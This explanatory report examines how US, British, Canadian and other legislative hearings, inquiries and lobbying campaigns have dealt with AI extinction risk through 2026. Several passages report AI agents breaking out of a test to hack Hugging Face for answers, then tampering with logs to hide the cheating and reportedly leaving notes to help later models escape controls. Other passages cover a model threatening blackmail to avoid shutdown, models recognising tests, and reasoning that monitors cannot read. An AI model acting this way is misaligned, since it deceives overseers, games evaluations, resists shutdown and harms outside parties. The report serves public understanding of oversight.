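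The main exception came in June 2025, when the House's temporary select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party heard testimony from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Members asked about losing control of AI smarter than people, and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said he was working on an AGI safety bill.

### Sanders's panel of April 2026

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, livestreamed a discussion from Capitol Hill about AI's "existential threat". Sanders sits with the Democrats, who did not control the Senate, so he could invite speakers but not put them under oath. His guests were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal; and, joining from China, Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing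 Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

The transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* begins with Sanders asking the panel whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. Tegmark thought Hinton was "sugarcoating it". Krueger put the risk above 50% if nobody acts. Zeng gave no number but said nobody has scientific evidence of how to keep superintelligence safe, though he was more hopeful than Krueger that it could turn out to be altruistic. Xue complained that international efforts on AI risk were fragmented, which he blamed on uncertainty about the risks, slow governments and the rivalry between major powers.

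A sceptic on the panel would have been useful. Krueger told viewers that surveys show most AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, between 38% and 51% gave an answer that high, depending on how the question was worded. That is alarming, but only the highest figure is a majority, and only just. Tegmark described an experiment in which an AI that faced being shut down at 5 p.m. threatened to reveal an executive's affair. He did not mention that the researchers had made up the company and the affair, and deliberately given the model few other ways to reach its goal.

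Sanders told the audience that there had been "no serious discussion" of the existential threat in the Senate. This was unfair to Blumenthal and Hawley, whose July 2023 hearing addressed the same threat with equally eminent scientists. Sanders overlooked that hearing despite his interest in the subject, which suggests that it had made little impression on other senators.

Most of the criticism was about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent tweeted that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard, and a Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also objected to the Chinese guests, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, so could American and Chinese scientists with each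 other, and that competition between the two countries didn't rule out cooperation on safety. Bessent's point does not weaken the scientists' argument, because an AI that its makers cannot control is dangerous whichever country sets the standard.

A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House and the Chinese government were considering putting AI on the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi in May. Sanders's panel had called for this kind of dialogue, but there is no sign that it influenced either government, and Bessent's reaction suggests that it didn't.

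### The breach of Hugging Face

Events then got more of Congress's attention than any witness had. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could hack, and it had loosened the models' safeguards for the test. The agents went looking for the answers instead of solving the problems. They used a previously unknown security flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and might have had the answers on its servers. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had hacked other organisations during tests, in three incidents that it had failed to notice for months.

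Researchers had long warned that an AI might pursue a goal in ways its developers did not intend and evade the people watching it. In this case, an AI did so outside a laboratory. OpenAI regained control, so the incident did not fully meet the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control.

On 10 August, 19 House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule open hearings at once and have the chief executives of the largest AI companies testify under oath (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). The same day, 29 Democrats sent Altman 23 questions (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). These were much sharper than most of the questions at the hearings. The Democrats asked how many times in the past year a model had acted outside its permissions, and how many of those cases OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. They also asked whether agents had left notes to help later models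 escape the company's controls, as Reuters had reported. Last, they asked what OpenAI still did not know about the incident.

The Democrats had to ask Johnson because they were in the minority. The majority party provides the chair and most of the members of nearly every committee, so it controls the schedule of hearings and any vote on a subpoena. Minority members therefore cannot convene a hearing or compel a witness (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). The minority can only use its right to call witnesses at hearings the majority has called. Johnson had met Altman in June, described the meeting as very productive, and favoured a light-touch approach. His spokesman did not respond when MeriTalk asked about the letter.

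Both companies answered the Democrats' questions, at least in part. Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) published the replies on 2 September, along with Casar's complaint that OpenAI's reply was "insufficient" and that the company had not released the logs. In a follow-up letter, Casar noted that OpenAI had pointed him to a conference talk, a blog post, technical reports and outside assessments, much of which anyone could already find online. OpenAI had published a long account of the incident on 26 August, two days after the Democrats' deadline. The Democrats' letter may have added some pressure, but reporters, security researchers and Hugging Face wanted the same information.

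### The September warnings and the Senate investigation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Other current and former employees of the two labs also voiced their fears publicly that week. Three Anthropic researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

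Hawley quoted that figure two days later in a letter to Altman that opened a Senate investigation of the breach. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", complained that the company had redacted important details from its public account, and gave it until 1 October to answer 16 questions and provide a wide range of documents. He had much the same complaints as the House Democrats, but he belonged to the majority and chaired a subcommittee, so he could follow his letter with a hearing.

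The subcommittee belongs to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Congress has no committee for AI, and the risk of a rogue AI arguably falls under disaster management.

### The Hawley hearing of 30 September 2026

Hawley invited Altman to testify, and Altman declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation arrived only on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but OpenAI could have sent somebody else. The meetings were presumably private, so the public learned nothing from them.

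Five witnesses testified under oath. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described the scale of the July incident. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Some 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. They then spent days trying to hide how they had cheated, including by interfering with logs. METR had published its investigation in August, so the senators probably learned more from the hearing than the public did.

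Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, called the recent incidents "warning shots". He told the senators that models were gaining abilities faster than researchers were improving the tools to monitor them. When Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how soon AI systems would communicate in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months". Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English that they could not fully understand. This matters because reading a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways to catch it misbehaving. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet.

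The fullest case for existential risk came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies are now training it to do the rest of their research. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance they would succeed by the end of 2028. If they did, he said, the labs would have swarms of AI workers hundreds of times larger than the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. People would be like a board of directors overseeing a company made up entirely of AIs, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was going on.

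Kokotajlo also argued that the labs would find it harder to notice if something had gone wrong. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so their good behaviour in tests will soon prove little. Their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting better at hacking, which they could use to destroy evidence of their actions. The first problem is more than speculation, because the agents in the July breach had some safety training and reasonable-looking scores on safety tests.

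Kokotajlo asked for the labs to be much more open. He said there had been several rogue swarms, at least one of which had seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems, but METR could investigate only one incident and got six days on the premises. He also asked for the labs to cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research and development from around half to, for example, 10%. This would slow the race to automate research and leave more computing power for safety work and for customers. He added that if the labs really did slow down, as their leaders said they wanted to, the trend lines of progress towards automated research would bend downwards. Few of the requests Congress has heard on AI risk include such a clear way to check whether they have been met.

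The other two witnesses dealt with more familiar harms. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, pointed out that criminal law on hacking usually requires proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an AI agent. He wanted developers to be strictly liable, so that they would pay for serious damage even if they had not been careless. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, described an attacker who used AI to try thousands of passwords on a Mexican water utility. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

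None of the five worked for a frontier lab or argued that loss of control is unlikely. According to reporters, the main disagreement was about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if America did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also worried about falling behind. Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy. This exchange was better than most on the subject because Gallego questioned the premise instead of repeating it.

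Hawley compared AI to any other product: "if you break it, you pay for it." He had announced a liability bill the day before the hearing, so the testimony can't have prompted it. The bill would make labs liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Liability is a sensible way to deal with harms like a hacked hospital. It's much less useful against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, and even a smaller catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay.

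### What happened to the bills

The most serious attempt at a law in 2026 was a negotiation between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. The negotiators were considering a duty of care that would require AI companies to demonstrate reasonable precautions against harm, according to the Reuters report *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the law would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

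The optimism had faded by 11 September, when negotiators were disagreeing about how far to go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI was the most supportive of the labs. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that Anthropic, some Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the industry would end up policing itself. By 29 September, the day before Hawley's hearing, the talks had stalled and a bill looked as though it might not appear before the November elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat published a separate framework on "catastrophic" AI risks around the start of October. This suggests that the two parties were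 not close to a deal.

Older bills also got new attention. In mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, which they had introduced a year earlier. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in the House, Ted Lieu, a Democrat who signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, were promoting a bill to require a kill switch that people can activate. Russell had asked the Senate for something similar three years earlier, to be used when an AI breaks into other computers. Nothing suggests that Lieu got the idea from Russell's testimony, but the case Russell described is close to what happened in July. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, were backing a broader bill, the Frontier Act.

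Sanders and Casar went furthest. In September they announced a bill to ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI, and to pause work on advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The announcement came more than four months after Sanders's panel and in the same week as the researchers' warnings. The panel may have helped Sanders settle on a position. He also held a closed session with scientists on 16 September, but he had already announced the bill by then.

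Any of these bills would have been hard to pass. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the elections, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a "HOAX". Congress had passed none of the bills by early December 2026, and any it has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Congress also did little to follow up on a 2024 recommendation by a bipartisan Senate group to spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI and on safeguards for it.

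### Hearings or incidents?

The three years before the breach give a rough idea of what hearings achieve when there is no emergency. In that time Russell and Toner explicitly warned Congress about human extinction, Bengio warned about losing control of superhuman AI, and Amodei warned about biological weapons made with AI help. The hearings led to press coverage, a few disclosures, a framework, and a bill that never got a vote. They weren't solely responsible for these results, because ChatGPT had made AI front-page news a few months before the first hearing.

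Within about a week of the breach and the researchers' warnings, members of both parties were promoting AI bills. Hawley and Blumenthal, who had heard more testimony on AI than almost anyone in Congress, wrote to the Senate's leaders that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. They did not cite their own hearings. Solender notes that the two parties now cooperate on major laws mostly after a crisis. According to Axios, the breach also led OpenAI to slow the release of one of its own models, before any committee had questioned anyone about the breach.

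The effect of the September 2026 hearing is harder to isolate because Hawley called it in response to the breach. Any bill that follows could be due to the breach, the researchers' warnings, the hearing or all three. But Hawley had already announced his liability bill, the Commerce talks had stalled, and Sanders had announced the ban, so the hearing didn't start any of the main efforts of that autumn.

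The earlier hearings may still have helped by preparing a few senators. When the incidents came, Hawley and Blumenthal knew which experts to call, and they had introduced a bill on testing for loss of control, S. 2938, ten months before the breach. Without the 2023 hearings, they might have had to spend September 2026 learning basics such as what an AI agent is. But Lieu and Moran also had a bill already, and they had not held a hearing on it. A law that grew out of S. 2938 would be the clearest evidence that preparation helped, but Congress has not passed one.

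## What have parliamentary hearings and inquiries in other countries achieved?

British select committees normally agree on a report, whereas a congressional committee can hold a hearing without ever stating its conclusions. Anyone can therefore look up what the British members thought of existential risk and check how well that judgement has held up.

### The Commons science committee

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the governance of AI in October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Oxford researchers Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne gave evidence in January 2023, nearly four months before Altman appeared in the Senate. MPs heard that AI could "kill everyone", according to Cherwell's *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI*.

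*The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report by the UK Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, set out twelve challenges in governing AI and listed the existential one last. The MPs noted that some people consider AI a major threat to human life, and reasoned that if those people might be right, the government should treat the threat as a matter of national security. They also urged ministers to include an AI bill in that November's King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws, but the speech contained no such bill. The government's reply to the report came out nine days after the speech, according to the inquiry's list of publications, UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*.

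The final report came out on 28 May 2024, two days before Parliament dissolved for an election. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported that by then the MPs thought existing regulators should go on handling AI in their own sectors, but that the next government should be ready to legislate if those regulators' powers fell short. In its press notice *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also worried that some companies had not let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, and wanted the next government to name those companies. The government replied in January 2025, more than seven months after the report.

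### The Lords inquiry into language models

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee gave a much firmer answer on existential risk in *Large language models and generative AI*, published in February 2024. The committee aimed to look three years ahead. It questioned 41 expert witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence and took advice from Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist.

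The peers first considered catastrophic risks, such as harms involving more than 1,000 deaths or £10 billion of damage. They thought these unlikely within three years but couldn't rule them out. They were more concerned that nobody had agreed on any warning signs. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told them that such signs were well understood for pandemics but not for the worst risks from AI.

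In its 2024 report on large language models, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee judged it "almost certain" that existential risk from AI would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that it would not within ten. It called wider concerns about this risk "exaggerated" and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities. The committee also thought the UK government had recently moved too far towards high-stakes AI safety and should pay more attention to commercial opportunities and near-term harms.

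Their main reason was that no existing system could pose such a risk. Stuart Russell told them that language models lacked, among other things, the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, which an AI would seem to need to overcome human resistance. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute also said that current systems' abilities were very different from those an existential threat would require. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the language model company Cohere, did not see a strong existential risk from such models. A Microsoft policy director expected AI safety to mature. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, was among those who saw the subject as a distraction.

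Several of these witnesses had a commercial interest in the answer. The peers knew of the general problem, because elsewhere in the report they warned about regulatory capture, where an industry shapes its own rules to suit itself. Russell had no such commercial interest, but his evidence supports the ten-year forecast less than the peers implied. He also told them he couldn't be certain that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix the shortcomings he had listed.

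The wording is also odd. On the scale British intelligence analysts use for such phrases, "highly likely" means about 80–90%. If the peers were using that scale, they left a 10–20% chance that an existential risk would materialise within a decade, which is about Hinton's figure for AI wiping out humanity. They probably didn't mean this, since they also called the likelihood a "remote chance", which means 5% at most on the same scale.

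### How the Lords' verdict has fared

The peers' three-year forecast ends in February 2027 and has been right so far. No AI has caused a disaster on the scale they described or threatened humanity's survival. Nobody can judge the ten-year forecast until 2034.

Their reasons are weaker now, though. The Hugging Face breach showed that AI agents can carry out a long plan, even if those agents could not overcome determined human resistance. An inquiry today could no longer rely on Russell's point about planning for reassurance.

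Concern about existential risk has grown, although the peers also hoped it would decline as people understood the technology better and developed it more responsibly. In September 2026, as staff at Anthropic and OpenAI voiced their fears, Hinton called a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade "not unreasonable", according to Constantin's *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026). British officials have also become more explicit about the risk. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on AI systems that may evade human control, and the AI Security Institute on a possible irreversible loss of control. Two months later, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a minister told MPs that many experts take this possibility seriously.

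Experts can all be wrong, and none of these statements shows how large the risk is, but they do make the word "exaggerated" in the summary look hasty. The report's best advice on the subject was that the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) should publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of how a catastrophe could come about and what the warning signs would be. If the institute had done this in 2024, the government could have compared the July breach with that assessment.

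### What the government replied

Michelle Donelan (2024), then the technology secretary, replied in April, giving a single answer to fourteen of the committee's findings and recommendations on risk. She described a government register of AI risks, including catastrophic ones, and the Institute's plans to test models for dangers including loss of control. She didn't commit to publishing the warning signs or say whether she agreed that concerns about existential risk were exaggerated.

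She was clearer about legislation, saying the government would not "rush to regulate" before it understood the risks. She accepted, however, that voluntary measures would not be enough in the long run, because companies were competing so intensely. She promised an update by the end of the year on new responsibilities for the developers of the most capable models, but her party lost the election in July.

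The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, followed up with a critical letter, which Donelan also answered. The letter's main complaints were about copyright and competition, according to *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*. A committee can only press the government on a few points, and these peers had already decided that existential risk was not a priority. Only seven of their report's 259 paragraphs dealt with it, as a peer complained in the House of Lords debate *Large Language Models and Generative AI*.

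### Superintelligence at the human rights committee

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, began an inquiry into AI in July 2025. That December it questioned Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how AI affects work and education.

Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP on the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, had just been sent an unsolicited copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against superintelligence co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and had read only the introduction. *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), the committee's transcript, records him calling the right to life the most fundamental human right and asking the professors how worried they were about superintelligence on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy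 answered "Eleven" and, when Swayne asked about building a bunker, said it wouldn't help. Mollick answered "a four or a five", but told members they should still listen to people who answer eleven.

The rest of the session was more useful. Yampolskiy argued that it hardly matters whether the public can trust the labs, because none of them has explained, even in a rigorous blog post, how it would control a superintelligence. Lord Murray asked how anyone could stop one from being developed. Yampolskiy admitted that no single tool would do it, and suggested bans, appeals to the self-interest of lab bosses, and a push towards narrow AI that solves one problem, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. He said regulators could tell narrow from general AI research by the training data, since a general system needs almost all the data there is, while a biological tool might need only DNA. He thought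 this would at best delay the problem.

Mollick preferred that governments watch for harms and respond quickly, because nobody can predict them all in advance. That approach makes sense for harms such as cheating in schools, but it can't work for a harm that leaves nobody to respond, and Mollick treated existential risk as a separate topic. He also gave members a good reason to distrust confident forecasts. In 2022, some of the world's best forecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and two labs' systems did so.

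The two witnesses disagreed, which was an improvement on the panel Sanders later put together in Washington. But Mollick told members he didn't know enough to estimate the danger from superintelligence, so they didn't hear a specialist argue that Yampolskiy was wrong.

The committee went on to question Google, Meta, Microsoft, the AI minister and LawZero, a safety non-profit founded by Bengio (UK Parliament, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*). In the summary of its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. The summary concentrates on discrimination, privacy and redress for people whom AI has harmed, and doesn't mention superintelligence. The proposed ban would do little about superintelligence, since a ban on uses doesn't obviously cover a model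 that escapes while a lab is still testing it.

### Ten gaps

The strongest British report on frontier AI came from a committee that had been studying AI's effects on the workforce. On 8 July 2026, the Commons Business and Trade Committee questioned ministers in what its chair, Liam Byrne, called the final panel of that inquiry (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Hugging Face announced the breach eight days later. In November the same committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published a report on AI safety and security, *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

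The committee's eleven members, from three parties, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The government has no legal right to examine a model before release and no power to halt its deployment. Companies don't have to report incidents, prove that a model is safe or let anybody verify their claims. The committee also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers and controls on how labs train, contain and use models internally. Internal controls are especially important for preventing loss of control. The July breach began in a test inside OpenAI, so a rule that applied only on release would have come too late.

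The MPs presented all this as economic policy. They cited estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that Britain would miss this opportunity without more safety, because people won't adopt a technology they don't trust. Less than three years earlier, the Lords had wanted the government to shift its attention from safety towards opportunity.

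Incidents probably caused much of the change. The MPs wrote that AI agents had broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. As in Congress, events made older ideas urgent. The science committee had already complained in 2024 that labs kept the Institute away from their models, and the business committee was still asking for a legal right of access.

The report also acknowledges a limit on what Britain can do alone, because most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside its jurisdiction. A power to stop deployment could keep a model out of Britain, but it couldn't stop a lab in San Francisco from training it. The committee has therefore asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it wants Britain to pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. The government has until mid-January to reply.

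### What a written reply is worth

The duty to reply is weaker in practice than it sounds. None of the replies to the three reports of 2023 and 2024 met the two-month limit. Ministers can also answer many recommendations at once, which makes it easy to skip an awkward one.

But a written reply commits a government to a position that others can quote later. In 2024 a Conservative minister accepted that Britain would eventually need binding rules for the most capable models. Labour won power that summer and said it would seek to legislate for them. By November 2026 Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety, as the business committee pointed out. Critics can therefore show that governments of both main parties accepted the case for binding rules and didn't act on it.

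The Lords had to choose between witnesses who disagreed and give their reasons. They seem to have chosen badly on existential risk, but readers can see which evidence they relied on and where it was thin. There is no comparable record for the Senate hearings of 2023, where no senator had to say whether they believed Amodei's warning about biological weapons.

American legislators can write the law themselves, as Blumenthal and Hawley tried to do. A British committee mostly makes requests, because the government controls most of the Commons' time and a backbencher's bill seldom passes without its support. Neither country had passed a national law on loss of control of AI by early December 2026.

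### Canada

Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics agreed in September 2025 to study the challenges of AI and how to regulate it. An unusually large share of its witnesses were campaigners against superintelligence. In November it heard from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian group that Yudkowsky co-founded, and in December it questioned Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run Conjecture, an AI safety company.

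In January 2026 the committee's witnesses included Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. At its next meeting it heard from David Krueger, and from Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Krueger and Tegmark joined Sanders's panel that April.

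Leahy wanted an international agreement against superintelligence that would also restrict and monitor its precursors, such as AI that improves itself. He told the House of Commons of Canada committee that Canada should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence on its soil, because such a system could overpower companies and even the country's national security services. Canada has no lab to rival OpenAI or Anthropic, so it would give up little for now by banning development. But a domestic ban would do little to reduce the risk unless other countries followed, so the international agreement matters more.

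Members had few chances to hear the opposite case from these panels. Leahy and Alfour, who work for the same company, were the only witnesses in their hour. In January Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the head of AI Governance and Safety Canada, had the first hour to himself because bad roads had delayed the other witness, Etienne Brisson of the Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by chatbots. MIRI appeared alongside Antoine Guilmain, a lawyer who specialises in cybersecurity and data protection. A lawyer with that background can tell a committee what the law already covers, but not whether an AI is likely to escape human control.

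It is hard to tell how much the members took in. After hearing from Krueger, Aguirre and Tegmark, the Conservative Gabriel Hardy asked Tegmark what AI could do for medicine and whether governments should help to find cures for chronic diseases (openparliament.ca). He may have been changing the subject or testing a central argument of campaigners, who often say that narrow AI can bring medical benefits without superintelligence.

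Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), claims that ControlAI's work "led to" this series of hearings, which would be an impressive result for a group with one member of staff in Canada. It is more plausible that ControlAI influenced the choice of witnesses than that it prompted the study, which covers AI regulation in general. Miotti runs ControlAI, Alfour helped to found it, and Leahy later appeared before a committee of the Senate of Canada as ControlAI's US director. Members who heard from Conjecture and ControlAI on different days may have thought they were getting two independent opinions.

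ControlAI says it has testified to two committees in each chamber of Canada's Parliament. One of them, the House industry committee, finished its hearings on AI in June 2026 and planned to report in the autumn. Its study also covered defence, autonomous weapons and public trust, so superintelligence was one topic among several (Mines Action Canada, 2026). Canadian House committees can ask the government to respond to a report, but the government has 120 days to do so, about twice as long as in Britain.

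### The European Union and Australia

The European Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence finished 18 months of inquiries in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its members wanted public debate to focus on AI's "enormous potential" to complement humans, and worried that Europe had fallen behind in the global AI race. They also saw threats to privacy and other rights, but did not focus on extinction.

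Two years later the European Parliament passed the AI Act, which requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The code of practice that companies can follow to comply with it lists loss of control as one of those risks. Europe now has binding rules of the kind that witnesses in Washington and London have been asking for, although the Parliament's special committee had done little to prepare for them. ChatGPT came out while legislators were still negotiating the act, and probably did more than the committee's work to bring general-purpose models into it.

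Australia's Senate set up a temporary select committee on adopting AI in 2024. That November, the committee recommended an economy-wide law on high-risk AI and said the law should list general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, as high-risk. In December 2025, the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead.

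## Do one-to-one briefings on extinction risk change what legislators do?

Since late 2024, ControlAI's staff have met British legislators one at a time, explained why AI might cause human extinction, and asked each to sign a public statement. The group has published a lot about its methods and results, so its work in Britain is the best case for judging whether private briefings change what legislators do.

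### What happens in a briefing

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began. García Martínez, the adviser who leads the work, first looked for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI. This was slow, so she started emailing people who had shown no interest, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She advises campaigners to keep following up politely, because a parliamentarian who doesn't reply may have missed the email, and to end each meeting by asking which colleague to approach next. Of the 140 first briefings she had given by February 2026, 126 were with parliamentarians and 14 were with staff alone.

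Two ControlAI advisers usually attend a briefing, which lasts about 45 minutes. They start with the 2023 extinction statement and hand over its list of signatories. ControlAI's guide describes parliamentarians scanning the page and remarking on names such as Bill Gates. The advisers then explain what worries the signatories. Their main point is that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they train an AI model on huge amounts of data. The model picks up abilities that nobody programmed, and looking inside it reveals little about how it works. The advisers may also bring polls, press cuttings and an Apollo Research experiment in which models schemed against their developers. They compare AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show that the product is safe before the public uses it. At the end they ask the legislator to sign.

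This explains well why a lab can't guarantee what its models will do. It doesn't show a legislator how AI could cause extinction, which would also require an AI that can evade people and has enough access to do great harm. Forty-five minutes is probably too short to make that argument, especially to someone who has only used a chatbot to draft a speech.

### What legislators sign

The British statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It says that specialised AI is good for growth, innovation and public services, but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls on Britain to deliver its promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

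Legislators signed the statement even though MPs and staff who saw it early had told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But the wording made signing easier than it may seem. The opening sentence is only a report of what other people have said, and it would be true even if those people were mistaken. Labour had already promised binding regulation, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy. The boldest claim, about security, uses "would" where a cautious scientist might have written "could". The statement doesn't mention the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants.

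### How many signed

By May 2025, about one in three of the legislators ControlAI had briefed had signed. By 5 May 2026, the group had 125 signatories after more than 160 meetings, according to lgonza and a co-author. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Those at Westminster were split almost equally between the two Houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons.

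The two authors also report that about 48.5% of the legislators who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. Across 160 meetings, that would be about 78 of the 125 signatures. The rate excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting started, who presumably account for the other nearly 50. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent politicians over 10,000 emails, but the authors attribute only five to ten signatures to these emails. Most of the rest of this group may have signed because a colleague had, or because ControlAI had written to them.

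If dozens of legislators signed without a briefing, some of those who attended a 45-minute one might also have signed had ControlAI just sent them the text. The conversion rate also covers only legislators who agreed to a meeting. ControlAI had no comparison group. It could have measured the difference the briefings made by choosing at random which legislators to invite first and counting signatures in both groups.

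About three people did the parliamentary work over sixteen months, which comes to four staff-years, or about 31 signatories per staff-year. García Martínez dates the first meetings to September 2024, and counting from then lowers the figure to about 25. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 staff in all, and some of the others got the campaign into the press and built the email tool. Counting the whole team's time gives roughly eight signatories per staff-year.

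García Martínez says the campaign's growth sped up over time. The first supporters were the hardest to get, the next few dozen came steadily, and after 40 or 50 the campaign began to spread from one parliamentarian to another. The published totals only partly fit this account, because growth later slowed. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that the campaign passed 100 signatories in December 2025, which works out to about eight a month in its first year. Over the next five months, to May 2026, it gained about five a month. In August, ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, still gave the total as over 125. Elections in Scotland and Wales two days after the May count probably cost the campaign some devolved members, and its staff had turned to drafting legislation. It may also have run short of legislators willing to sign.

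### The comparison with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. Two of the eight didn't count members of a national or devolved legislature at all. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months. The authors give totals and staff numbers for the other six but don't divide one by the other. The last column below does.

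| Campaign | Legislators | Time | Parliamentary staff | Legislators per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | about 3 | 31 |
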